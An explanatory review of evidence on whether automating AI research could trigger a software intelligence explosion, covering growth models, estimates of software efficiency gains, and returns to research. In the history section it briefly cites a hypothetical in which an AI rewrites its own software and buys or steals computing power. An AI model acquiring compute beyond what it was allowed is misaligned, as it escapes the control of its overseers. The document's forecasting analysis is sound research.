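# What past software gains in AI tell us about the results of a much larger research effort

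## What is a software singularity, and why does it matter for forecasts from research spending?

A software singularity is a hypothetical scenario in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) keeps accelerating while the stock of computer chips and the number of human researchers stay the same. AI systems would do the research that improves AI systems, the improved systems would do more of that research, and each round would take less time than the one before. Some authors call this a software intelligence explosion. It has not happened yet, and researchers disagree about whether it can. Much of their evidence is historical. AI software has improved quickly for more than a decade while the number of people working on it grew, and the relation between the two is one of the few clues to what a much larger research effort would achieve.

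### The inputs to AI progress

AI systems get better partly because developers buy more or better chips, which give them more computing power, or compute. The rest of the improvement is software progress, which includes better algorithms, data and training methods, and better ways of running a finished model. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, also counts the "scaffolding" around a model, such as the programs that let it use a web browser. Many authors use "algorithmic progress" to mean much the same thing as software progress.

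Researchers usually measure software progress as an efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. If a new method trains a model as good as last year's with a quarter of the compute, training efficiency has risen fourfold. Inference, the running of a finished model, has its own efficiency, and a method can improve either one without the other. This measure misses some progress. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by training an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a conversation and giving it a simple interface, and Forethought asks how anyone would measure that step.

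Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips. A year later it has 20,000 of the same chips, and its engineers have found methods that need half the compute for the same result. Its effective compute has quadrupled, because the new training run would have taken 40,000 chips with the old methods. An undated set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, applies this arithmetic to the largest training runs of the preceding decade. Physical compute grew about fourfold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so effective compute grew about tenfold a year.

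Software progress requires labour to think up ideas, write code and interpret results. Research input means this labour, counted in researchers or, where machines do some of the work, in researcher-equivalents. Researchers also need experiment compute, the computing power they use to test their ideas. This is separate from the compute for final training runs and the compute that would run AI researchers, though all three draw on the same chips.

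How far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution (σ), a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. A laboratory with a fixed budget of experiment compute could then go on adding researchers forever and its output would only creep towards a ceiling. The simplest models of a software singularity leave experiments out. Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, warns that such a model overstates the case if experiments matter a great deal and better software does not make them much cheaper. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

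### The forecasting question

Suppose a company, a state or a population of AI researchers multiplied the effort that goes into AI software many times over. Would capabilities grow in proportion to the effort, faster, or hardly at all?

A government with a large budget could try this with people, but the supply of able people would limit it. Automation could go much further. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that the compute of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Their estimate assumes AI systems that match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, and it depends heavily on the assumption about cost. Forethought points out that the first systems able to do all of this research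 might need thousands of seconds of machine thought to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, at least until efficiency improved.

Chan and colleagues support the case for a large speed-up by suggesting that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with ten times fewer researchers, or with researchers ten times slower. That seems right, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding researchers. A tenfold cut would leave good ideas untried and chips idle, whereas many of the researchers added in a tenfold expansion may end up pursuing the same ideas and waiting for the same chips.

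Researchers working in parallel repeat some of each other's work. Economists account for this with a duplication penalty (λ), an exponent of at most 1 applied to the amount of research effort. If λ were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in staff would count as tenfold. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this "stepping-on-toes effect" in recent models of AI progress to a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995.

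A forecaster also has to distinguish annual research effort from the cumulative total. A field with 100,000 past researcher-years and a constant staff of 10,000 researchers doubles its cumulative research input in ten years. With ten times the staff, and ignoring duplicated work, the first doubling takes one year, the next takes two, and the one after that takes four. A single large increase in spending therefore speeds up progress only temporarily, unless the budget keeps growing or something else enlarges the workforce.

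### Gains, effort and feedback

The implications of past software gains depend on three quantities that people often confuse. The first is the size of the gain, which is how much the compute needed for a given result fell. The second is the research effort the gain took. The third is feedback, the extent to which a gain leads to more research.

The returns to software research (r) is the number of doublings of software efficiency that come from one doubling of cumulative research input. As an invented example, suppose that computer vision and chess programming have each made their software sixteen times as efficient, which is four doublings. Over the same period, cumulative research input grew fourfold in computer vision, or two doublings, so r is 2. In chess programming it grew 256-fold, or eight doublings, so r is 0.5. The efficiency gains alone don't show this difference, but it affects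 what more research would achieve. If cumulative research input in each field grew another sixteenfold and the old relation held, efficiency would rise 256-fold in computer vision and fourfold in chess programming.

Even with its high r, the vision field has no singularity as long as people do all the research. Better software does not add researchers, and with a constant staff, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

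Feedback becomes complete at full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do every task in AI research that people do now. From then on, doubling inference efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much work as the one before, but with twice the workforce it takes only about 70% of the time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, so it takes twice as long even with twice the workforce. Progress therefore accelerates in the first case and keeps slowing in the second, even though past gains were identical. The threshold is an r of 1, where every doubling takes as long as the last. Epoch AI calls the accelerating outcome "foom" and the slowing one "fizzle", names it borrows from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

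Reducing the compute needed to train a model does not by itself let developers run more copies of it, although they can use the saved compute to train a larger and more capable model. Epoch AI notes that its computer-vision data measure training efficiency, which is not exactly the kind of efficiency involved in the loop.

Full automation is also a much stricter condition than heavy use of AI by researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, but still cannot complete some tasks at all. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that we can infer much about the remaining tasks from progress in coding. Developers train models on automatic checks of whether code works, but no comparable check exists for choosing a hypothesis or recognising that an approach has failed.

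### From Good's explosion to a fixed stock of chips

The loop is an old idea. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton", teaching it about its own workings, and then having it design a larger successor that would cost far less for what it could do. His better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

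Good's argument does not establish how much better each machine will be than the one that designed it, or how much harder the next improvement will be to find. If each improvement were smaller than the last and took longer to find, his premises would hold but there would be no explosion. Good did guess at the returns, suggesting that if someone could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, an ultraintelligent one would probably cost only twice as much, but he had no data to check this.

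Good's explosion also involved hardware. The machine he described in 1962 was to be larger as well as more economical, and the one he described in 1965 could improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". Later writers put the idea into equations. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000 modelled AI labour that speeds up Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper chips. Sceptics can reply that new chips need new factories, which take years to build whoever designs the chips.

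Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, moved closer to the software-only version. He turned Good's claim into a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrated it with a pile of uranium, in which the reaction grows or dies away according to whether each neutron leads, on average, to more or fewer than one successor. In his fastest scenario an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals the use of existing computers, and so need not wait for new chip factories. Extra hardware still plays a part in that scenario. The stricter version rules it out, and Epoch AI credits the name "software singularity" to Tom Davidson, a researcher now at Forethought. His model of 2023 had covered every input, including hardware research and rising spending on chips, as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* recounts; the later work isolates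 software. (A talk by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), used the similar phrase "software-limited singularity" for a different question, whether an early singularity would be slower and more predictable than a late one.)

Forethought holds the stock of chips fixed, though nobody expects it to stop growing, to find out whether software alone could sustain an acceleration. If it could, slow chip production would not prevent one. Software improvements also feed back into research faster than hardware improvements do. Chan and colleagues observe that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once. Much of the policy debate is about governing AI through hardware, by having governments track chips or require safety tests for models above some amount of training compute. Rapid software progress would soon make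 such thresholds obsolete.

Epoch AI calls the assumption of fixed hardware conservative, because a growing stock of chips would run still more AI researchers. But all the historical evidence comes from years when hardware was growing fast, and Epoch AI suggests that better hardware may have let researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, some of the gains that an estimate of r attributes to research effort would not have been possible on fixed hardware.

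In this context, a mathematical singularity is a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, which is more than the conjecture requires. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes real AI progress will do this. Some limit would intervene first. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, so an acceleration could sustain itself for a long time without being a singularity in this sense.

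### Units and yardsticks

Writers on the subject express growth in several ways, including doubling times and log points. A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, so software whose efficiency rises fourfold a year has a doubling time of six months. Log points are the natural logarithm of a ratio, usually multiplied by 100, so a doubling is about 69 log points. Log points are convenient because they add where factors multiply. In the example of the 20,000 chips, hardware and software each contributed about 69 log points, for a total of about 139, which is the fourfold rise in effective compute.

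Two other measures track what AI systems can do. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled human would need. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, so that models can be compared even if they have not been run on the same tests. Both measures rise when developers buy more chips as well as when they find better methods, so neither is enough on its own to determine how much of the improvement came from software.

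## How large have the pure software gains been?

The compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard has fallen by a factor of two or three a year on the lower estimates, and by ten or more on the higher ones. The estimates differ partly because there is little data and partly because they measure different things. Some of the measured gain appears only when developers train larger models, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips may not get it.

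### Measuring an efficiency gain

Researchers measure an efficiency gain by choosing a level of performance and dividing the compute an older method needs to reach it by the compute a newer method needs. The standard example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding by Hernandez and Brown that by 2019 a developer could train a classifier to AlexNet's level with 97.7% less compute. The newer method therefore needed 2.3% of the original compute, a gain of about 44-fold. Over seven years, that is about 1.7-fold a year, so the required compute halved roughly every 15 months.

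For language models, researchers often measure software gains at a fixed loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019, when OpenAI released the model, and 2026. That is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, or 94 log points a year (ln 700 / 7 ≈ 0.94). They give no source for the 700-fold figure, and training time can only stand in for compute if the hardware is the same at both dates, so the figure is best treated as an illustration.

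Both calculations assume that somebody has trained a new model to an old standard. Developers of leading models rarely do this, so most estimates come from records of existing models. An analyst needs each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability. Developers often keep training compute secret. Capability is hard to compare because models reach the top of most benchmarks within a few years, and a benchmark that every new model passes can't be used to rank them.

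Epoch AI describes two ways to estimate a rate of software progress from such records. One is to choose a narrow band of capability, plot the training compute of the models in it against their release dates, and measure the slope of the line through them. Each band holds only a handful of models, so the slope can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two models implies a fivefold gain in a month, or about 240 million-fold in a year. More likely, the two companies had software of different quality at the same time.

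The other way is to fit an equation that relates compute, date and performance across all the models at once. This uses more of the data, but the answer depends on the form of the equation. A common simplification is to assume that software quality depends only on the date, so that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of one prominent estimate.

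### Estimates for training

A prominent estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports the result as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold gain each year, which most authors round to three. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the implied total as 22,000-fold, over a period in which the physical compute behind language models grew about ten million-fold. Because the data end in 2023, the estimate can't settle how fast software improves now.

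Newer work gives higher numbers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given score was falling. Their main approach gave a sixfold fall per year. Two other approaches in the paper gave tenfold and twentyfold, so the estimate depends considerably on the choice of method.

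In 2025, Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, fitted trend lines to estimate catch-up progress and got a median of sixteenfold. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match a given level of capability falls once a leading model has reached that level. Taking into account everything he knew, he guessed twentyfold.

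Anson Ho of Epoch AI, first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, now estimates total software progress in training at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and says he might give a different number on another day. One of his cross-checks compares GPT-3 with the much later gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute but scores far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He used the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match the later score, and got a gain of two- to fivefold a year. This is well below his best guess, though it leaves out some of what has improved since. The data seem good enough to show that training efficiency rises several-fold a year, but not to determine whether the rate is closer to threefold or tenfold.

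### Estimates for inference

Inference efficiency matters more directly to automated research than training efficiency does. Developers don't publish it either, so *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from market prices.

The researchers collected old snapshots of the prices that companies charged per token (a fragment of text, often a short word) between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark to get the cost of running the whole test. Simpler comparisons miss the number of tokens used, and a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive to use if it writes thousands of tokens before answering. The researchers then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell.

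On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell about 5.3-fold a year. On a mathematics test modelled on the AIME, an American school competition, it fell about 11.7-fold. Prices also fall when competition squeezes profits and when chips get cheaper, so the paper corrects for both. Counting only open-weight models, which leave sellers little room for a markup because anyone may download and run them, brought the fall to about 4.6-fold on both tests. Hardware costs were dropping by about 30% a year, and dividing by 1.43 to remove that effect left 3.2-fold on GPQA Diamond and 3.3-fold on the mathematics test.

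Those figures apply only to models on the price-performance frontier, meaning models that no earlier model beat on both cost and score. Across all the open-weight models in the data, the corrected rate was 1.9-fold a year on the mathematics test and 0.85-fold on GPQA Diamond, where a number below 1 means that a given score became more expensive. The paper suggests that many developers were optimising for other things, such as speed. A buyer who wants cheap performance would choose from the frontier, but a widely used figure of threefold a year depends on a selected sample of about thirty observations per test.

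The table puts the main estimates on a common scale.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Reported range | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training, image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – | 54 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training to GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5× | – | 94 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 99 |
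| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, many benchmarks | 6× | 2–50× | 179 |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining, catch-up | 16× | 2–200× | 277 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference on GPQA Diamond, 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× | 117 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. The inference range is a 90% interval, Scher's is an 80% interval around his overall guess of twentyfold, and most of the others are 95% intervals. With updated data, Epoch AI gives a much wider interval for the 2024 estimate, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

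### Why the estimates disagree

The threefold figures for training and inference agree partly by coincidence, because developers can trade one against the other. If they train a small model for longer than would be economical for training alone, the model is cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more training compute gives roughly a tenfold saving in inference. The cost of running models can therefore fall because training budgets grew, without any new ideas. Tadepalli also notes that uncorrected price declines range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the performance level.

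Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, which helps to explain why Scher's figure is so high. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. This is usually counted as a gain of more than thirtyfold, but that leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without letting anyone reach a higher one on the largest available compute budget. A research effort trying to go beyond the best existing model would have no larger model to copy, so catch-up rates are a poor guide to what it would achieve. But distillation can't be the whole explanation, because some of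 the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

Software gains can create new capabilities as well as make old ones cheaper. An efficiency gain is easy to define for a level of performance that old models reached. For a level that none of them reached, somebody has to guess how much compute the old methods would have needed, and for some abilities no amount might have been enough. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute on science and mathematics benchmarks. These models also cost much more to run. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of using the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as each fixed level of performance got cheaper, and that performance on GPQA Diamond improved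 only about half as fast when the cost of the test was held constant.

Most of the training estimates also miss much of post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem solver, because few developers disclose how much compute those stages use. This makes software progress look slower than it is. Tuning models to the benchmarks has the opposite effect. Epoch AI guesses that this second effect is modest because models carry some of their gains over to other work, but no one has measured either effect well.

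*Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the gain attributed to better algorithms came from better training data. Early language models were trained on raw web pages, whereas developers now filter and rebalance the text, and often generate it with other models, to suit the tasks they care about. Epoch AI finds the argument largely persuasive and cites the industry's spending on data as a sign that data matters. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion. Better data would also explain why capabilities kept improving in 2025 while training compute grew little.

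The direct evidence is more mixed. In 2024, Ho and colleagues split the gain into two parts: reaching the same performance with less data, and reaching it with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most of the gain came from the first part. Better data would have that effect, but so would an algorithm that learned more from the same text. In a later post for Epoch AI, Ho calls the result weak evidence for Millidge's view, because the confidence intervals are very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the answer. A large comparison of datasets cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the comparison's designers claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. A factor of three over a decade is small next to 22,000. Newer datasets and synthetic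 text may have contributed much more, but nobody has published an experiment that would settle this.

The distinction affects any forecast based on research effort. If better data came mainly from paying experts to write and check examples, the number of AI researchers is the wrong measure of what produced the gain. Where larger models generated the data, some of the gain came from the compute that trained and ran those models.

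### Gains that depend on scale

All the estimates so far treat a software improvement as a single multiplier. Under that assumption, a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this for training, and their results change how the historical figures should be interpreted.

The gain can be defined as a function of compute. If an old method needs compute *C* to reach some result and a new method needs *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain at that scale is *f*(*C*). The improvement is scale-invariant if *f* is constant and scale-dependent if *f* rises with *C*, in which case the same discovery gives a larger gain to a developer with more compute.

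The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component of a system to see how much it contributes. The team took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and swapped individual parts for alternatives. These parts included the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network during training) and the way the network encodes word order. After each swap, they measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and common schedules for adjusting the learning rate made almost no difference.

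The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the switch to the transformer from the older long short-term memory network (LSTM), predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the researchers measured only 7.9-fold when they made all the changes together. Including estimates from other work for techniques they had not tested, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold. The historical estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold, about 290 times larger.

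To test whether the gains depended on scale, they trained modern transformers, LSTMs and "retro" transformers, which lacked several improvements made after 2017, at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The modern and retro transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the later improvements acted like fixed multipliers on compute. The LSTM fell further behind as scale increased. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, the gap was about 77-fold.

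A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting a rule of thumb. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models and comparatively little for more training data. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. For small models the two recipes give similar results, but Kaplan's wastes more compute as scale grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas rather than by experiment, and they acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which recipe the developers used.

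Extrapolated to the typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, the pieces multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the scale-invariant changes together | 2.6× | 12% |

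Two innovations account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. The total equals about 2.1-fold a year and falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain that gap, as could many small improvements that the team did not examine.

The gains are much smaller at small scale. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the paper estimates the whole decade's software progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold it attributes to Moore's law over ten years. Software progress looked so much faster than hardware progress partly because people measured it on models that were growing quickly.

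Measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline model. Suppose developers train a series of transformers, each with more compute than the last, without discovering anything new. All of them use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Measured against an LSTM, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year, but against an ordinary transformer their advantage stays at twofold, so the growth rate is zero. Efficiency measured against an old baseline can therefore keep rising for as long as developers keep increasing compute.

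Cunningham and colleagues write that the work shows "conclusively" that the usual single-multiplier model is wrong, which seems too strong. Epoch AI objects that the experiments are tiny and that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. LSTMs have also had far less tuning than transformers at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the gap. However, the two large innovations still account for most of the reconstructed gain when they change the difference in slope by 25% either way. The claim that some important gains grew with scale seems well supported, but the precise figure of 352-fold does not.

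In a deliberately extreme model from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms help only until they reach the level that the available compute can exploit. The usual assumption is that capability equals *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Their model replaces this with min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. If hardware limits *T* to 10, raising *A* from 2 to 10 lifts capability from 20 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 has no effect unless *T* also rises.

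Real gains are unlikely to stop so abruptly, but the historical record has a version of the same problem. After developers adopted the transformer, its measured advantage over the LSTM kept growing because they trained larger models. An analyst who credits all of that growth to research will overestimate what researchers can achieve when their largest training run can't grow. With a fixed stock of chips, a company can still make its largest run somewhat bigger by training for longer or taking chips away from other uses, but this increase is small compared with the growth of the past decade.

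Counting only the scale-invariant gains would understate the pure software gains, because the transformer was a real discovery that would have helped a developer whose budget never grew after 2017. The scale-invariant gains were 2.6-fold over eleven years, or about 9 log points a year, against 99 for the 2024 estimate. Tadepalli includes them as one of four inputs to a pooled estimate. The modern transformer has a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels, and spreading that over the same eleven years gives roughly 1.5-fold a year, or 39 log points. This leaves out better data and post-training, so the true figure for a fixed budget was probably higher. The calculation still suggests that a good deal of the headline rates of threefold or more came from growing compute.

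Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the past record may understate what a determined search on fixed hardware could find. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to work at that scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have an incentive to look for methods that make better use of the compute they already had, as university laboratories with small budgets do now. This is plausible, but there is little evidence about how productive the search would be, and companies have always had reasons to make training cheaper.

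These results also provide little evidence about inference, which the experiments did not measure. Improvements from data may depend less on scale too, although Gundlach and colleagues note that nobody has settled this.

### The software share of longer time horizons

Efficiency gains are one way to isolate software progress. Another is to ask how much of the improvement in what AI systems can do came from software. The evaluation organisation METR measures time horizons on a set of software and research tasks. According to Tadepalli, the 50% time horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Developers also used much more compute for training over that period.

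Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), used a statistical model to separate software progress from growth in physical compute. They assumed that the time horizon grows in proportion to effective compute when both are on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, growth in physical compute and growth in software efficiency add up. They estimated software progress at about 127 log points a year, or roughly 3.5-fold. Tadepalli combines this with a separate estimate that the training compute of leading models grew 4.5-fold a year, or 150 log points. Software's share of the combined growth is 127 out of 277, or about 46%.

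The interval around the software estimate implies a share between 31% and 71%. Tadepalli checked the share with other data and got 40% using the 2024 pretraining estimate in place of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's figure, and 52% using the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. These checks have some of the same weaknesses, especially the poor data on training compute since 2024, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

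If the 46% figure is right, and software had kept improving at the same rate while training compute stayed fixed, capabilities would still have risen quickly, with the time horizon doubling about every 285 days instead of the observed 131. The ends of the interval give doubling times of about 6 months and 14 months.

That calculation adds the two growth rates, which assumes that software and compute contribute separately. The scaling experiments give reason to doubt this assumption. If part of the software gain existed only because training runs were getting larger, freezing compute would have removed that part too, and the time horizon would have grown more slowly than the 46% share implies.

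## How much progress has a doubling of research effort bought?

In most of the software fields studied, central estimates suggest that a doubling of research effort brought 0.8 to 1.6 doublings of efficiency. That range includes 1, the threshold for a software singularity, and the uncertainty around most of the individual estimates is wider than that range. The estimates also depend on how much of the progress an analyst credits to researchers rather than to the hardware they used, which was growing at the same time.

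### The Jones model

Nearly all of these estimates use a model from the 1995 growth theory of Charles Jones, which is also where the duplication penalty comes from. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software and *R* the research input per year. Then

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The left-hand side is the rate at which efficiency improves. On the right, θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is the duplication penalty, so if λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of improvement takes four times as many researchers.

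The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which turns the left-hand side into a proportional growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

If β is 0, a constant staff raises the software's efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage gain that the same staff can achieve in a year. If β is 2, each doubling cuts that gain to a quarter.

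The returns to software research, r, combine the two exponents. Suppose that research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates. The growth rate of *A* is then constant, which is only possible if *R*^λ rises exactly as fast as *A*^β. That means λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*, so

r = λ/β = (growth rate of *A*) / (growth rate of *R*)

If efficiency doubles every year and research input doubles every two years, r is 2. Defining r in terms of cumulative research input gives the same value, because when annual effort grows exponentially, its running total eventually grows at the same rate. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

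The last equation lets us estimate r with a shortcut, dividing one growth rate by the other. This is reliable only once both growth rates are steady, and in a young field they may not be.

The model also shows why the threshold for r is 1. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and in the model *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. If λ is smaller than β, every improvement lowers the growth rate.

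Even if the model is right, an estimate of the ratio r is enough to forecast whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how sharply. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 84% as long.

### The economy as a whole

Economists first used the model for entire economies. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues applied it to the United States and to several individual technologies. For the whole economy, *A* was total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

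*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-examined the American data. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year, or about 2.5-fold in total, while research input grew by 5.15% a year, or nearly thirtyfold. The shortcut gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate was about 0.32, which assumes that λ is 1 and puts β at about 3.1. With those values, each doubling of productivity takes more than eight times as much research as the last, which is why Bloom and colleagues concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. If AI software behaved like the American economy, automated research on fixed hardware would slow down quickly.

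Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the same data with a more careful statistical method and got a similar figure, 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056. But that standard error is valid only if λ is positive, meaning that more research does speed up progress, and the data barely support this. Productivity and research input both rose so steadily (their correlation is 0.974) that 67 years of observations contain only as much information about the separate exponents as roughly three independent data points would. A formal test did not rule out a λ of zero. When the researchers resampled the data 100 times, six of the samples gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slowed progress.

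The measure of research input is probably poor, since it would be strange if research had contributed nothing to productivity. Bloom and colleagues divided American investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This is a rough way to count researchers, and a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. The low r for the economy is believable to anyone who already accepts that this kind of research drove productivity, but the data alone don't establish it. The AI estimates rest on much less data.

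### Computer chess

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has by far the best records of any software in this literature. Its developers estimate how much each update raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. They have also worked out how much the rating rises with more computing time. Erdil and colleagues used this effect of computing time to convert rating gains into efficiency gains, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers test proposed changes. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency over about a decade and a daily record of research input.

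The best fit gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 on r. The threshold of 1 is a little over one standard error above this estimate, so the chess data suggest a slowdown but don't rule out an acceleration. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than those for other kinds of software because the chess data are better, and considers it weak evidence against "foom".

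The number of tests and the program's efficiency did not rise in lockstep, as the economic series did, so the researchers could estimate the two exponents separately. The data fit poorly with the hypothesis that testing had no effect (p = 0.004). But when fitted to the first 80% of the data, the model predicted the rest only slightly better than a version that ignored testing.

The shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other would have put r at about 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value, because Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. The two estimates differ because growth had not settled at a steady rate. With an r of 0.83, a 23% annual rise in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency, so the fitted model implies that Stockfish's much faster growth was already slowing. A forecaster using the shortcut would have expected automated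 chess research to accelerate, when the fitted model predicts that it would slow. For most other AI software, the records are too sparse to detect this kind of error.

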